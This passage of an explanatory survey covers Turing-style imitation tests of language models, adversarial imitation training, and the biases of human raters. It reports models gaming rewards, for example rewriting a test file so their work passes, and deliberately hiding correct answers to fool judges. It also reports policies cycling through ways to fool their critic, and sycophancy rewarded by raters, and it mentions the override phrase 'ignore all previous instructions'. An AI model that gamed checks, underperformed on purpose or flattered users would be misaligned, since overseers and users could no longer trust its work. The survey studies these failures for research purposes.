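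The comparison has a weakness that matters more for plausibility judgements. The verifier in the network example knows the correct answer because she picked the network herself. The judge in a Turing test has to decide whether each reply is sensible and may get it wrong. Suppose a machine replies sensibly in only 40% of conversations, and the judge accepts all of those and 60% of the others. The judge then accepts 76% of conversations, above the 75% threshold. Running more tests gives a more precise estimate of this figure but doesn't lower it. Repetition protects against luck, and a skilled questioner can expose many tricks, but neither helps with a kind of mistake the judge doesn't notice.

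Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, build this dependence into their definition. They let any agent imitate any other, and used language models as both imitators and judges. An imitator passes if the judge's probability of identifying it correctly is at most

1/2 + ε

where ε is a small margin above chance. The result is always relative to a particular judge. One could instead require that an imitator's replies match its target's in every possible context, but Mitropolsky and colleagues point out that there is no good way to test this, because there may be infinitely many contexts.

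They also show that an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. If every copy of an agent knows a certain password, the judge can ask for it, and an imitator that has never seen it will fail however capable it is. French (1990) had argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* that human experience works much like such a password. He accepted that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but objected that only something that had lived a human life could pass.

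French's evidence was a class of questions that he called subcognitive, because the answers depend on unconscious associations. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could measure such reaction times in a group of people the day before the test, then see which player's times were closer to theirs. If that seems unfair, the interrogator could instead ask players to rate how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Most people would find "Flugblogs" awful and "Flugly" rather sweet, because "Flugly" reminds them of "snugly" and "cuddly". Players could also be asked to rate dry leaves as hiding places, or pens as weapons.

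French illustrated the problem with the Turing test by describing an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there agree to certify a machine as able to fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and jet planes fail, and so would bats and hummingbirds. French thought the Turing test was a test for thinking like a human, just as the philosophers' test is one for flying like a seagull.

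French's prediction that machines would fail now looks much weaker than his account of what the test measures. He assumed that a machine could hardly acquire these associations without living as people do, but language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, which contains many of them. Even so, the only correct rating for dry leaves as a hiding place is the one people tend to give. A machine that gives this rating has shown that it can predict people's answers, but that may be weak evidence that its answers on other subjects are correct.

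### Imitation as a goal for research

In 1995, Hayes and Ford worried more about what researchers would build to pass the test than about what a pass would prove. In the species test, the machine has to persuade the judge that its human opponent is the machine. It needs to monitor the impression it makes, defend itself against suspicion and hide any talent that people lack. They concluded that the test calls for "an artificial con artist". They compared disguising a machine's abilities to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane, and pointed out that engineers made real progress on flight only after they stopped trying to copy birds.

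They also thought the test was a poor experiment because a machine passes when the judge detects no difference, which may mean either that there is none or that the judge failed to ask the right question. The test also does not measure partial progress, since a player who seems wrong in a tenth of its replies will almost always lose. Shieber's argument helps with the first problem by showing how much a good questioner can learn from repeated tests, but it gives no reason to make imitation the aim of research. French later came to a similar view in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), arguing that computers should interact with people rather than imitate them.

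The Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque objected that open conversation gives a machine too many ways to avoid a question. It can joke, change the subject or take offence, and a judge may find this more human than a direct answer. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, relied on such evasions. The organisers of a 2014 contest announced that it had passed the Turing test after it fooled a third of the judges, slightly more than the 30% in Turing's prediction. But it handled plain questions badly in an exchange that Scientific American later published. When a questioner named Scott asked how many legs a camel has, it replied "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" and asked about his job. It gave the same answer when he asked how many legs an ant has.

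The exchange supports both Levesque and his opponents. A questioner who insisted on an answer exposed the program within a few lines, as defenders of the test would expect, but some judges in the contest had failed to do so. Levesque preferred multiple-choice questions that people find easy and that have a definite answer, such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Charm doesn't help, because the score depends only on accuracy. But a correct choice doesn't show how a machine reached it, and language models later scored over 90% on questions of this kind without settling the argument about whether the models understand them.

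### The penalty for being right

The interrogator in Turing's game can't see the players, partly so that a machine isn't penalised for its appearance. But a machine can still be penalised for being better than people at arithmetic. Suppose people get a certain kind of sum right 80% of the time. A person will then get ten in a row right about 11% of the time, while a machine that never makes mistakes always will. If the interrogator initially thought a player was equally likely to be a person or this machine, ten correct answers make the player about nine times as likely to be the machine as a person. To avoid being identified this way, the machine has to get about one sum in five wrong, and its errors have to resemble human ones.

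The same applies to any question on which people make mistakes. If most people believe a myth, a machine that repeats it will usually be harder to detect than one that corrects it. Where people are nearly always right, the test rewards accuracy, because wrong answers look suspicious. But a perfect imitator would be exactly as accurate as the people it imitates, so any greater accuracy is a disadvantage. A developer who used judges' verdicts as a reward would train the machine to withhold correct answers to questions that most people get wrong.

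People can also incur this penalty. Hayes and Ford report that some judges at the Loebner contest rated a human participant as a machine because her paragraphs were long, well written and informative.

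## Imitation tests of today's language models

Large language models can now pass the kind of test that Turing described. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chatted with a person and a machine at the same time. When the machine had suitable instructions, people could not reliably tell which was which. The first results appeared as a preprint in 2025. Researchers have since run similar tests in Finnish, in speech, with one particular person as the target of the imitation, and with language models as the imitators or the judges. In most of these tests, correct answers do little to raise a machine's score and can lower it.

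### The three-party test

In each of Jones and Bergen's games, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with two witnesses, one human and one AI. Both witnesses tried to convince the interrogator that they were the human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which one they thought was human and gave a reason. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. This produced 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

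The AI witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. All three language models received a basic prompt that told them to convince the interrogator they were human and gave them the rules and some recent news. In other games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

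A system's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator chose it as the human. If interrogators guessed at random, the expected win rate would be 50%.

| AI witness | Persona | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
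| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A win rate near 50% could mean that a model is very hard to tell from a person, or that the interrogators weren't trying. ELIZA is a check on this, because anyone paying attention should usually be able to spot it. Interrogators chose the human in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so they were not just guessing. This shows that they could detect a crude machine, but not that they would have noticed a subtler difference.

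With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human significantly more often than chance in both groups. Strictly speaking, the interrogators were therefore telling it apart from people but mislabelling which was which, and reversing all their verdicts would have made them right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem in a short chat. A machine can beat most of them by matching interrogators' expectations of a human more closely than real people do.

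### What decided the verdicts

Interrogators made small talk about things like the witness's job or day in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's language (27%), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23%). Some said they could just tell. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, an earlier experiment by the same group, similarly concluded that style and social or emotional cues mattered more than traditional signs of intelligence.

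Knowing the answer to a question could count against a witness. Interrogators' verdicts tended to be more accurate when they were based on a witness's ignorance. One interrogator, for example, wrote that a witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". Jones and Bergen note that a language model therefore has to pretend not to know things that most people don't know.

Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for making a chatbot drop its role. Few tried this, and those who did may have been better at the game. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models have learned from so much writing about them. The undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific group and were more accurate, but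 they did better with almost every strategy, so the questions alone don't explain the difference.

The persona prompt provides a rough test of how much presentation matters. It added nothing to what GPT-4.5 had learned in training, yet it raised the model's win rate from 36% to 73%. GPT-4o can answer questions on almost any subject, but it did no better than ELIZA, a program with no such knowledge. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explained that the successful models won by making mistakes as a human would, not by displaying knowledge.

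Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test now measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. More precisely, it measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human and differs from their idea of an AI. ELIZA won some of its games because interrogators didn't expect an AI to be rude or sarcastic. *HAL* (2026), which draws on the same transcripts, calls the test an imperfect proxy even for humanlikeness.

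Jones and Bergen don't accept that the models passed only through superficial tricks, because a model has to seem more human than about half of the real people it competes with. But if interrogators decide mainly on style, a stylistic trick can beat most people. Competing against a real person makes the test harder to pass without making interrogators give more weight to what the witnesses know.

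### Time, judges and prompts

Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with 205 people from Prolific, who had to talk for the full 15 minutes and exchanged a median of 22 messages with each witness. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. LLaMa had won 65% of its five-minute games against the Prolific group, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little, although a drop of this size could be due to chance. Much longer conversations could still expose models that pass as human for 15 minutes. But in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people were not significantly better at picking out the real discussion from ones that models had written for several speakers when the discussions were longer.

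The interrogators were also ordinary people with no training or feedback and no reward for being right. Those who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently more accurate, but Jones and Bergen did not specifically recruit experts. They cite three-party tests of older language models in which interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) argues that the classical Turing test covers only a small part of natural conversation, and proposes a version in which several people and AIs talk together.

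The most serious objection is that the result depended on the prompt. Without the persona, both models did significantly worse than chance among the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen reply that every machine needs instructions, including ELIZA, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. Their reply is a fair defence of the pass, but the 73% is still a result for one model with one prompt. The human witnesses had no such instructions, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

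### A test in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own prompt. They expected it to fail in Finland, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Each judge asked both a person and the model at least three questions. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

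The judges did no better than chance. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The experiment was small and had no crude machine like ELIZA as a check, which weakens the evidence. If judges could identify the human two-thirds of the time, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about half the time. The researchers also told the model to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue.

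In 23 exchanges, the judges cited colloquial language as evidence that a respondent was human. They were right in only two, undecided in six and wrong in 15, because the model usually wrote the more colloquial-sounding answer. They did better when they looked for known strengths and weaknesses of language models.

The prompt that ChatGPT wrote for itself included the aim "not to appear intelligent or helpful". It also instructed ChatGPT to forget details, contradict itself now and then, and avoid balanced, analytical arguments. A correct answer about daily life in Finland could still help it pass, but expert knowledge would be out of character. Facts may also not be enough when judges want to hear about experience. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or training discipline.

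### Imitating one person

A machine can pass for a human without resembling anyone in particular. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces the Personal Imitation Game, in which a friend of the target has to tell the target from an impersonator. When groups of three friends played without any AI, the interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds.

The researchers then built an AI impersonator of the lead author with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, using a ten-year archive of 434,085 messages he had sent or received, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. His friends did not know an AI was playing. When it competed with a friend who was also pretending to be him, interrogators chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance,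 so it is unclear whether the AI was more convincing than a friend or less convincing than the author.

The AI mostly gave itself away by overdoing the author's style, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times. Facts about his life also mattered. One interrogator recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The AI didn't pick up on the reference in the same exchange. In another game, it mentioned an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, and the interrogator wasn't sure the author had ever been to New York.

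Correct answers can therefore help in this game, but only if they are about the target's life. To stop interrogators from identifying the target with questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", the researchers made players discuss an imaginary emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on the roof of a skyscraper.

### Speech

Spoken conversation was much harder for machines. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech. They recorded conversations, most of them 20 to 60 seconds long, between the systems and 28 volunteers, and removed those in which a system revealed that it was an AI. In an online game, 397 people then made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was human.

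Every system failed the imitation test. Listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. The systems were from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The main problem was how the systems spoke, rather than the content of their replies. When raters scored the conversations on 18 qualities, the systems came close to people on logical coherence and on remembering what the other speaker had said. They did worse on rhythm, stress, hesitation, emotion and manner, partly because they agreed, apologised and thanked people too much. Unlike Jones and Bergen's interrogators, the listeners could not ask questions to test what a system knew. A system that answered more questions correctly but sounded the same would probably have got the same score.

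### Models as judges

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) turned Jones and Bergen's transcripts into a test for machine judges. Each of its 557 items contains two conversations from the same game, one with the human witness and one with the AI, and the judge must pick the one with the human. The original interrogators were right in 55% of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 76%. The best score, 89%, came from GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of text from language models.

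The comparison somewhat favours the model judges. The human interrogators had to think of questions and decide within minutes, while the models read finished transcripts. The best model judges were also released after the AI witnesses, so their training data may have included text written by those systems.

The persona also reduced the accuracy of model judges, from 96% to 59% for Claude and from 93% to 58% for GPT-5.5. The human interrogators' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero was hardly affected, but it identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, whereas Claude and GPT-5.5 always did. Hager and colleagues suggest that GPTZero is more a detector of language models than of AI in general.

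This benchmark measures only how accurately judges identify who wrote the messages, which is known for every item. Whether the witnesses' statements were true matters only if a judge uses it as a clue.

### When the target knows more than people do

In all the tests with human targets, a machine gains little by knowing more than people do. This changes if the target is a capable model. If the target gets a question right 95% of the time and the imitator only 40%, a wrong answer multiplies the odds that the judge is talking to the imitator by 12.

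Mitropolsky and colleagues tried this with nine language models, using their generalised version of the Turing test. In each of 2,160 trials, a judge talked either to a copy of itself or to a different model imitating it. The judges asked about maths, science, logic, coding or facts in about 63% of the trials that the researchers classified, far more often than Jones and Bergen's interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning. Still, nearly all of those trials also contained questions about style or identity.

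The researchers scored each model on how often it fooled judges and how often it judged correctly. Ranking the nine models by combined score gave the same order as an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, except that two pairs of neighbours were reversed. Imitation scores alone matched the index less closely. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the second-best imitator but only sixth on the index, and GPT-5.4 fooled judges 91% of the time but judged correctly only 55% of the time.

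To check whether the models were relying on style, Mitropolsky and colleagues repeated some of the trials and told the judges to ignore style. Most results stayed about the same, although some changed when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge. Longer conversations helped only good judges. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude, Claude detected the imitation 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more, but Gemini kept fooling Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, regardless of the number of turns.

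This is the only one of these tests whose scores provide much evidence of how accurate a machine's answers are on general subjects, and that evidence is indirect. Better imitators may just be better at following instructions or copying a style. The judge also compares each reply with what it would have said itself rather than with the truth, so an imitator may reveal itself by correcting one of the judge's mistakes.

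## Training a model to pass for a human or an expert

A developer can also use an imitation test to train a model. A second model judges many thousands of the first model's answers, and the developer keeps adjusting the first model so that the judge more often mistakes its answers for a person's or an expert's. Researchers call this adversarial imitation. It requires examples of good answers, but its basic form needs no human ratings and no way to check whether an answer is correct. It may teach a model to be right as often as an expert or only to write like one, depending largely on which differences the judge can detect.

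### The training loop

The developer starts with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers from people or from a stronger model. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The policy answers some of the same prompts.
2. A discriminator, also called a critic, learns to tell the demonstrations from the policy's answers. In the basic version, it outputs D, the probability that an answer is a demonstration.
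3. Reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to give answers with a high D.
4. The policy's answers have now changed, so the developer trains the discriminator again.

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon adapted it in 2016 to imitate experts' decisions. The setup resembles Turing's game, except that the judge learns from every round. If the policy finds a phrase that raises D and starts using it everywhere, the phrase becomes evidence that the policy wrote the text, and the retrained discriminator scores it lower. A reward model that stays fixed during training can't make this correction.

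Suppose experts give a certain answer to a prompt with probability ρ, and the policy gives it with probability π. If the discriminator trains on equal numbers of expert and policy answers, the best D for that answer is the one that maximises

ρ · log D + π · log(1 − D)

At the maximum, the slope ρ/D − π/(1 − D) is zero, which gives

D = ρ / (ρ + π)

If experts give the answer 30% of the time and the policy gives it 10% of the time, D is 0.75. An answer therefore earns a high reward if the policy gives it less often than experts do. In their appendix, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, work out the policy's average reward under this ideal discriminator:

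average D = 1/2 − 1/4 · Σ (ρ − π)² / (ρ + π)

The sum runs over all possible answers and is zero only if ρ equals π for every one of them. The policy can therefore reach the maximum of 1/2 only by giving each answer, including the wrong ones, exactly as often as the experts do.

### What the discriminator cannot detect

The same formula applies if the discriminator responds only to certain features of an answer. Then ρ and π are the probabilities of each combination of those features, and the policy has to match the experts only on those features.

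Suppose experts are right 95% of the time, and a policy writes in exactly their style. The table shows the policy's average reward with two ideal discriminators, one that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones and one that detects only style.

| Policy's accuracy | Discriminator can tell right from wrong | Discriminator detects only style |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
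| 100% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

With the style-only discriminator, a policy that is right 40% of the time scores as well as the experts, so training does not reward it for becoming more accurate. With the other discriminator, its score rises a lot as it becomes as accurate as the experts, but falls slightly if it makes fewer mistakes than they do, as in the Turing test.

In 2023, many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that crowd workers rated such models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on targeted tests, imitation had closed little or none of the gap in ability, except on tasks that were well represented in the training examples. The models had copied ChatGPT's style much more than its knowledge, and the raters were in much the same position as a discriminator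 that judges only style. The models were trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, without a discriminator, but the result showed that a model could seem competitive with a better one without becoming as accurate.

### Comparing each answer with an expert's

A critic can do better than this if it can check an answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, introduced a method called Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO). One language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and gives a final answer. The critic receives the question and two unlabelled final answers, one from an expert and one from the policy. It reasons in writing, then picks one answer or declares a tie.

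On maths problems, the critic is prompted to pick the correct answer, not the one that came from an expert. In one example, the task was to make 24 from 20, 45, 10 and 23. The critic calculated that (45 − 23) + (20 / 10) is 24 and that (20 + 45 × 2) − 23 is 87, so it picked the first.

The critic earns 1 point for picking the expert's answer and, on maths, 0.55 for a tie. It therefore does best to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. The policy earns 1 point if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. Without ties, the critic would have to guess whenever both answers were equally good, and the policy would get a random reward for a correct answer. In the run that Cai and colleagues describe, the critic eventually declared a tie about 70% of the time. The scoring still leaves some incentive to deceive, because a wrong answer that the critic picks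 earns more than a correct answer that ties.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on small Qwen2.5 models using three tasks: Countdown, DeepMath and poetry writing. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 maths problems, many of them much harder than Countdown. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the human one. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and the share of comparisons won for poetry. The "best alternative" is the best of the other training methods that used no checker, and the last column shows results for training with verifiable rewards.

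| Task and model size | Before training | Best alternative | RARO | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | None |

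Adversarial imitation can make a model more accurate, even though its reward comes entirely from a critic's judgement. It still trails training with verifiable rewards by 3.3 points on Countdown, a gap that could be due to chance, and by 6.7 to 9.6 points on DeepMath. The larger gap on DeepMath fits with its answers being harder to check, since checking one often means solving the whole problem, while a Countdown answer can be checked with a few sums.

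The trained critic also helps choose between answers. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic picked one through a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 58% to 68%. A critic that responded only to style would be unlikely to produce this improvement.

Conditions on the maths tasks were favourable. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown demonstrations, and the researchers discarded the puzzles it could not solve. DeepMath includes a reference answer for every problem. Matching the "expert" therefore meant being right, which would not hold if the experts made mistakes. A final answer such as "y = x" also contains very little style for a critic to rely on.

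Poetry had neither advantage. GPT-5 preferred the model's poem in only 25% of comparisons, though this was a large improvement, and there is no independent standard for checking GPT-5's preferences. Rewards on this task rose and fell during training. Cai and colleagues add that the critic's preferences are hard to interpret and may change greatly from one stage of training to another.

### Adding a check of the result

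Where an automatic check exists, a developer can combine it with a discriminator. Damani and colleagues call their version Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL). It multiplies two numbers:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, 0 if it fails) × D

A wrong answer earns no reward, however much it resembles an expert's. The average reward is the share of answers that pass, multiplied by the average discriminator score D of those answers. Of the policy's answers, the discriminator trains only on those that have passed, so the policy no longer loses reward by making fewer mistakes than the experts.

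Damani and colleagues first applied VARL to fixing bugs in Python programs. They used 22,000 human-written fixes as demonstrations and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the policy. A fix counted as correct if the program then passed all its tests. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. A model trained on the tests alone was about as accurate, but it tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. People usually change as little as possible, and VARL's edits were close to theirs in size. A model trained only on the discriminator's score learned to make small edits but became no more accurate.

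A second experiment used a faulty check. The model had to solve a Countdown puzzle by completing one file and returning it with a second file that contained the test. Training rewarded the model if its solution passed the returned test, so it could succeed by rewriting the test. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, had written the demonstrations, and 10% of them cheated this way.

When the faulty check was the only reward, the policy soon stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the test instead. It cheated more than 96% of the time. The usual penalty for straying from the starting model did not prevent this at either strength the researchers tried. They suggest that a cheating answer can reuse so much of the starting model's text that it incurs little penalty. With VARL, the policy cheated only 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with a sound check.

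Cheating increased briefly early in VARL's training, then fell back. Damani and colleagues think that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the policy had written the answer. The formula for D shows how this could happen. If 90% of the policy's passing answers cheat but only 10% of the demonstrations do, an ideal discriminator gives cheating answers a D of 0.1 and honest ones a D of 0.9. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because an ideal discriminator would have pushed the policy towards cheating as often as the demonstrations, and the policy ended up cheating much less. The researchers caution that the method won't always prevent such behaviour. By the same formula, if most of the demonstrations had cheated, the discriminator would have rewarded cheating.

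Stories can't be checked automatically, so a language model judged whether the policy's story was better than a human one. VARL raised the share of the policy's stories that a different, stronger judge preferred to human ones from 2% to 22%. Training on the first model's judgement alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories.

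This experiment also showed how easily a discriminator can come to rely on a surface feature. When the researchers gave the discriminator full stories, it depended heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated widely during training. The results were steadier when they gave it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead.

### Why one critic improved accuracy and the other did not

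RARO's critic improved accuracy without a check, while VARL's discriminator did not. Differences in task can't fully explain this, because both studies included Countdown puzzles, and VARL's discriminator alone brought no meaningful gain on those either. The comparison is inexact because the puzzles differed in format and in the quality of their demonstrations. The critics also differed in ways that affect whether they could detect a mistake.

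VARL's discriminator received one candidate answer at a time, without an expert answer for comparison, and gave a probability without writing out any reasoning. In the bug-fixing task, it also could not run the program. It could detect how much the proposed fix changed the faulty program, but it would have had to trace what the code did to determine whether the fix worked.

One of the test programs shows how little a correct fix can differ from a wrong one. The program was supposed to sort a list of numbers, but it stored the output of Python's sort command, which is empty, instead of the sorted list. The model that had only imitated human fixes changed other lines but left this mistake in place. The model trained with VARL made the same changes but also moved the sort command to its own line, which made the program work. Both versions looked like careful human edits.

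RARO's critic had an expert's answer for comparison, could work through the problem in writing before deciding, and was told to look for the correct answer. Cai and colleagues removed some of these advantages one at a time, using the smallest model on DeepMath. The full method reached 41.3% accuracy. Without written reasoning, the critic labelled every pair a tie, and the policy's accuracy was 35.9%, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations. When the critic judged answers singly instead of in pairs, accuracy was 36.9%. The differences are only a few points, but they suggest that both the reasoning and the comparison helped.

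The critic also has to be trained on the policy's past answers. Without a store of these, RARO's policy cycled through ways of fooling the critic, returning to each one after the critic had stopped detecting it, and accuracy fell to 35.4%. Damani and colleagues kept a similar store, so its use doesn't explain the difference between the two studies.

A critic's training labels may matter as much as its design. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) argue that labelling every expert solution as good and every policy solution as bad teaches a critic to recognise style. They instead labelled a policy's solution as good if its final answer matched the expert's. They also put errors into expert solutions and labelled those as bad, so that writing like an expert no longer guaranteed a good label.

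The researchers compared the labels on a set of school maths problems, using a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. The policy reached 31% accuracy with labels that ignored whether the answers agreed, and 56% with labels based on agreement. The correlation between the critic's score and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 when they added the corrupted expert solutions. Adding these solutions hardly changed the policy's accuracy, but it made the critic better at picking the best of several answers.

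This critic wrote no reasoning and scored each solution without an expert solution to compare it with. So a fairly simple critic can learn to track correctness if its labels track correctness. But comparing a final answer with an expert's is very close to a verifiable reward whenever the expert is right. The result is therefore better evidence that such a check can be built into a critic than that a critic can work without one. In the main experiments by Fanconi and colleagues, a reward that checked the answers directly also gave higher accuracy in all nine combinations of model and dataset, though sometimes by only a point or two.

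### Rewards for sounding human

Some developers want a model to sound human for its own sake, especially in companion chatbots. NatureSelect trained one with a reward from a judge that had learned to tell human messages from machine-written ones. The company's report, *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), describes two versions of the judge. One received only the message, while the other also received the preceding conversation.

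The judge that could not see the conversation did better on tests. It was right about 91% of the time on ordinary examples, compared with 89% for the other judge, and 91% of the time on difficult examples, compared with 31%. The difficult examples included odd outputs that earlier judges had misclassified. Yet this judge was much worse as a reward. The policy learned to produce natural-sounding messages that ignored the logic of the conversation, which the judge could not detect. Zhang and colleagues concluded that only the judge with access to the conversation was usable for training. A discriminator's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a poor guide to what a policy will learn from it, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the discriminator misses.

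The finished chatbot scored 3.12 on a public test of how human its dialogue seemed, up from 2.85 for its starting model. On the company's own test of memory for the conversation, sense of time and common sense, the score fell from 45% to 35%. The reward for sounding human probably didn't cause that fall. The score had already dropped to 29% during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, which also rewarded empathy, recovered part of the loss.

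A judge may be a poor guide for training even when it can compare each reply with a real one. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. A language model compared each prediction with the person's actual reply and gave it a total score of up to 2 for having a similar meaning and including all the same information. The judge was not updated during training, so its weaknesses remained when the policy found them.

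The judge's scores rose steadily, to about 1.4 for a model that replied directly and 1.8 for one that reasoned first. But the models became worse at predicting people's real replies. The average log-probability they gave those replies (higher is better) fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4 for the model that replied directly and −10.2 for the one that reasoned. Two human annotators, who didn't know which replies were real, compared the models' replies with the real ones and chose the more natural and appropriate. The models trained on the judge's scores won none of these comparisons, while the untrained model won 36.5%. The trained models' replies were long and over-accommodating, full of needless affirmations and extra details. Few people talk that way, but such a reply can still score well because it can contain everything the person said.

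Training directly on the real replies worked better. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the log-probability to −1.72 and the share of comparisons won to about 47%. In another version, the model reasoned before replying, and the researchers rewarded reasoning that made the person's actual words more probable. This raised the log-probability to −1.24 and the share won to almost 50%. With only 100 test examples, however, the difference from ordinary fine-tuning could easily be chance. Reasoning had made the results worse when the reward came from the judge, because it helped the model find replies that the judge overrated.

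Gandhi and colleagues were trying to predict what people would say, so a win rate near 50% is close to the best result they could hope for. It doesn't measure whether the replies were true or the advice in them sound. In one example, the mother of a sick child with a rash actually replied that she had better take the child to the doctor. The model that reasoned before replying had her offer to call the doctor and stay at home, while the fine-tuned model had her suggest that the child "should go to the doctor", as if the child would go alone. The researchers preferred the offer to stay at home because it was more like something a mother would say, which doesn't establish whether the rash needed a doctor.

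## What human judges reward besides accuracy

Human raters reward correct answers when they can recognise them, but they also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, sound confident or look well organised. Researchers have measured these tendencies in training data, controlled experiments and the votes behind public chatbot rankings. Each can lead raters to accept a wrong answer, but some of what looks like bias is a reasonable preference. For example, raters may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because the user is right.

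### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic collected to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a formula to predict people's choices from these features. The formula was right for about 71% of new pairs.

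All else being equal, no single feature of a reply changed the chance that people would prefer it by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user consistently had one of the largest effects, though an authoritative tone had a larger one in some versions of the analysis. People were also more likely to prefer truthful replies.

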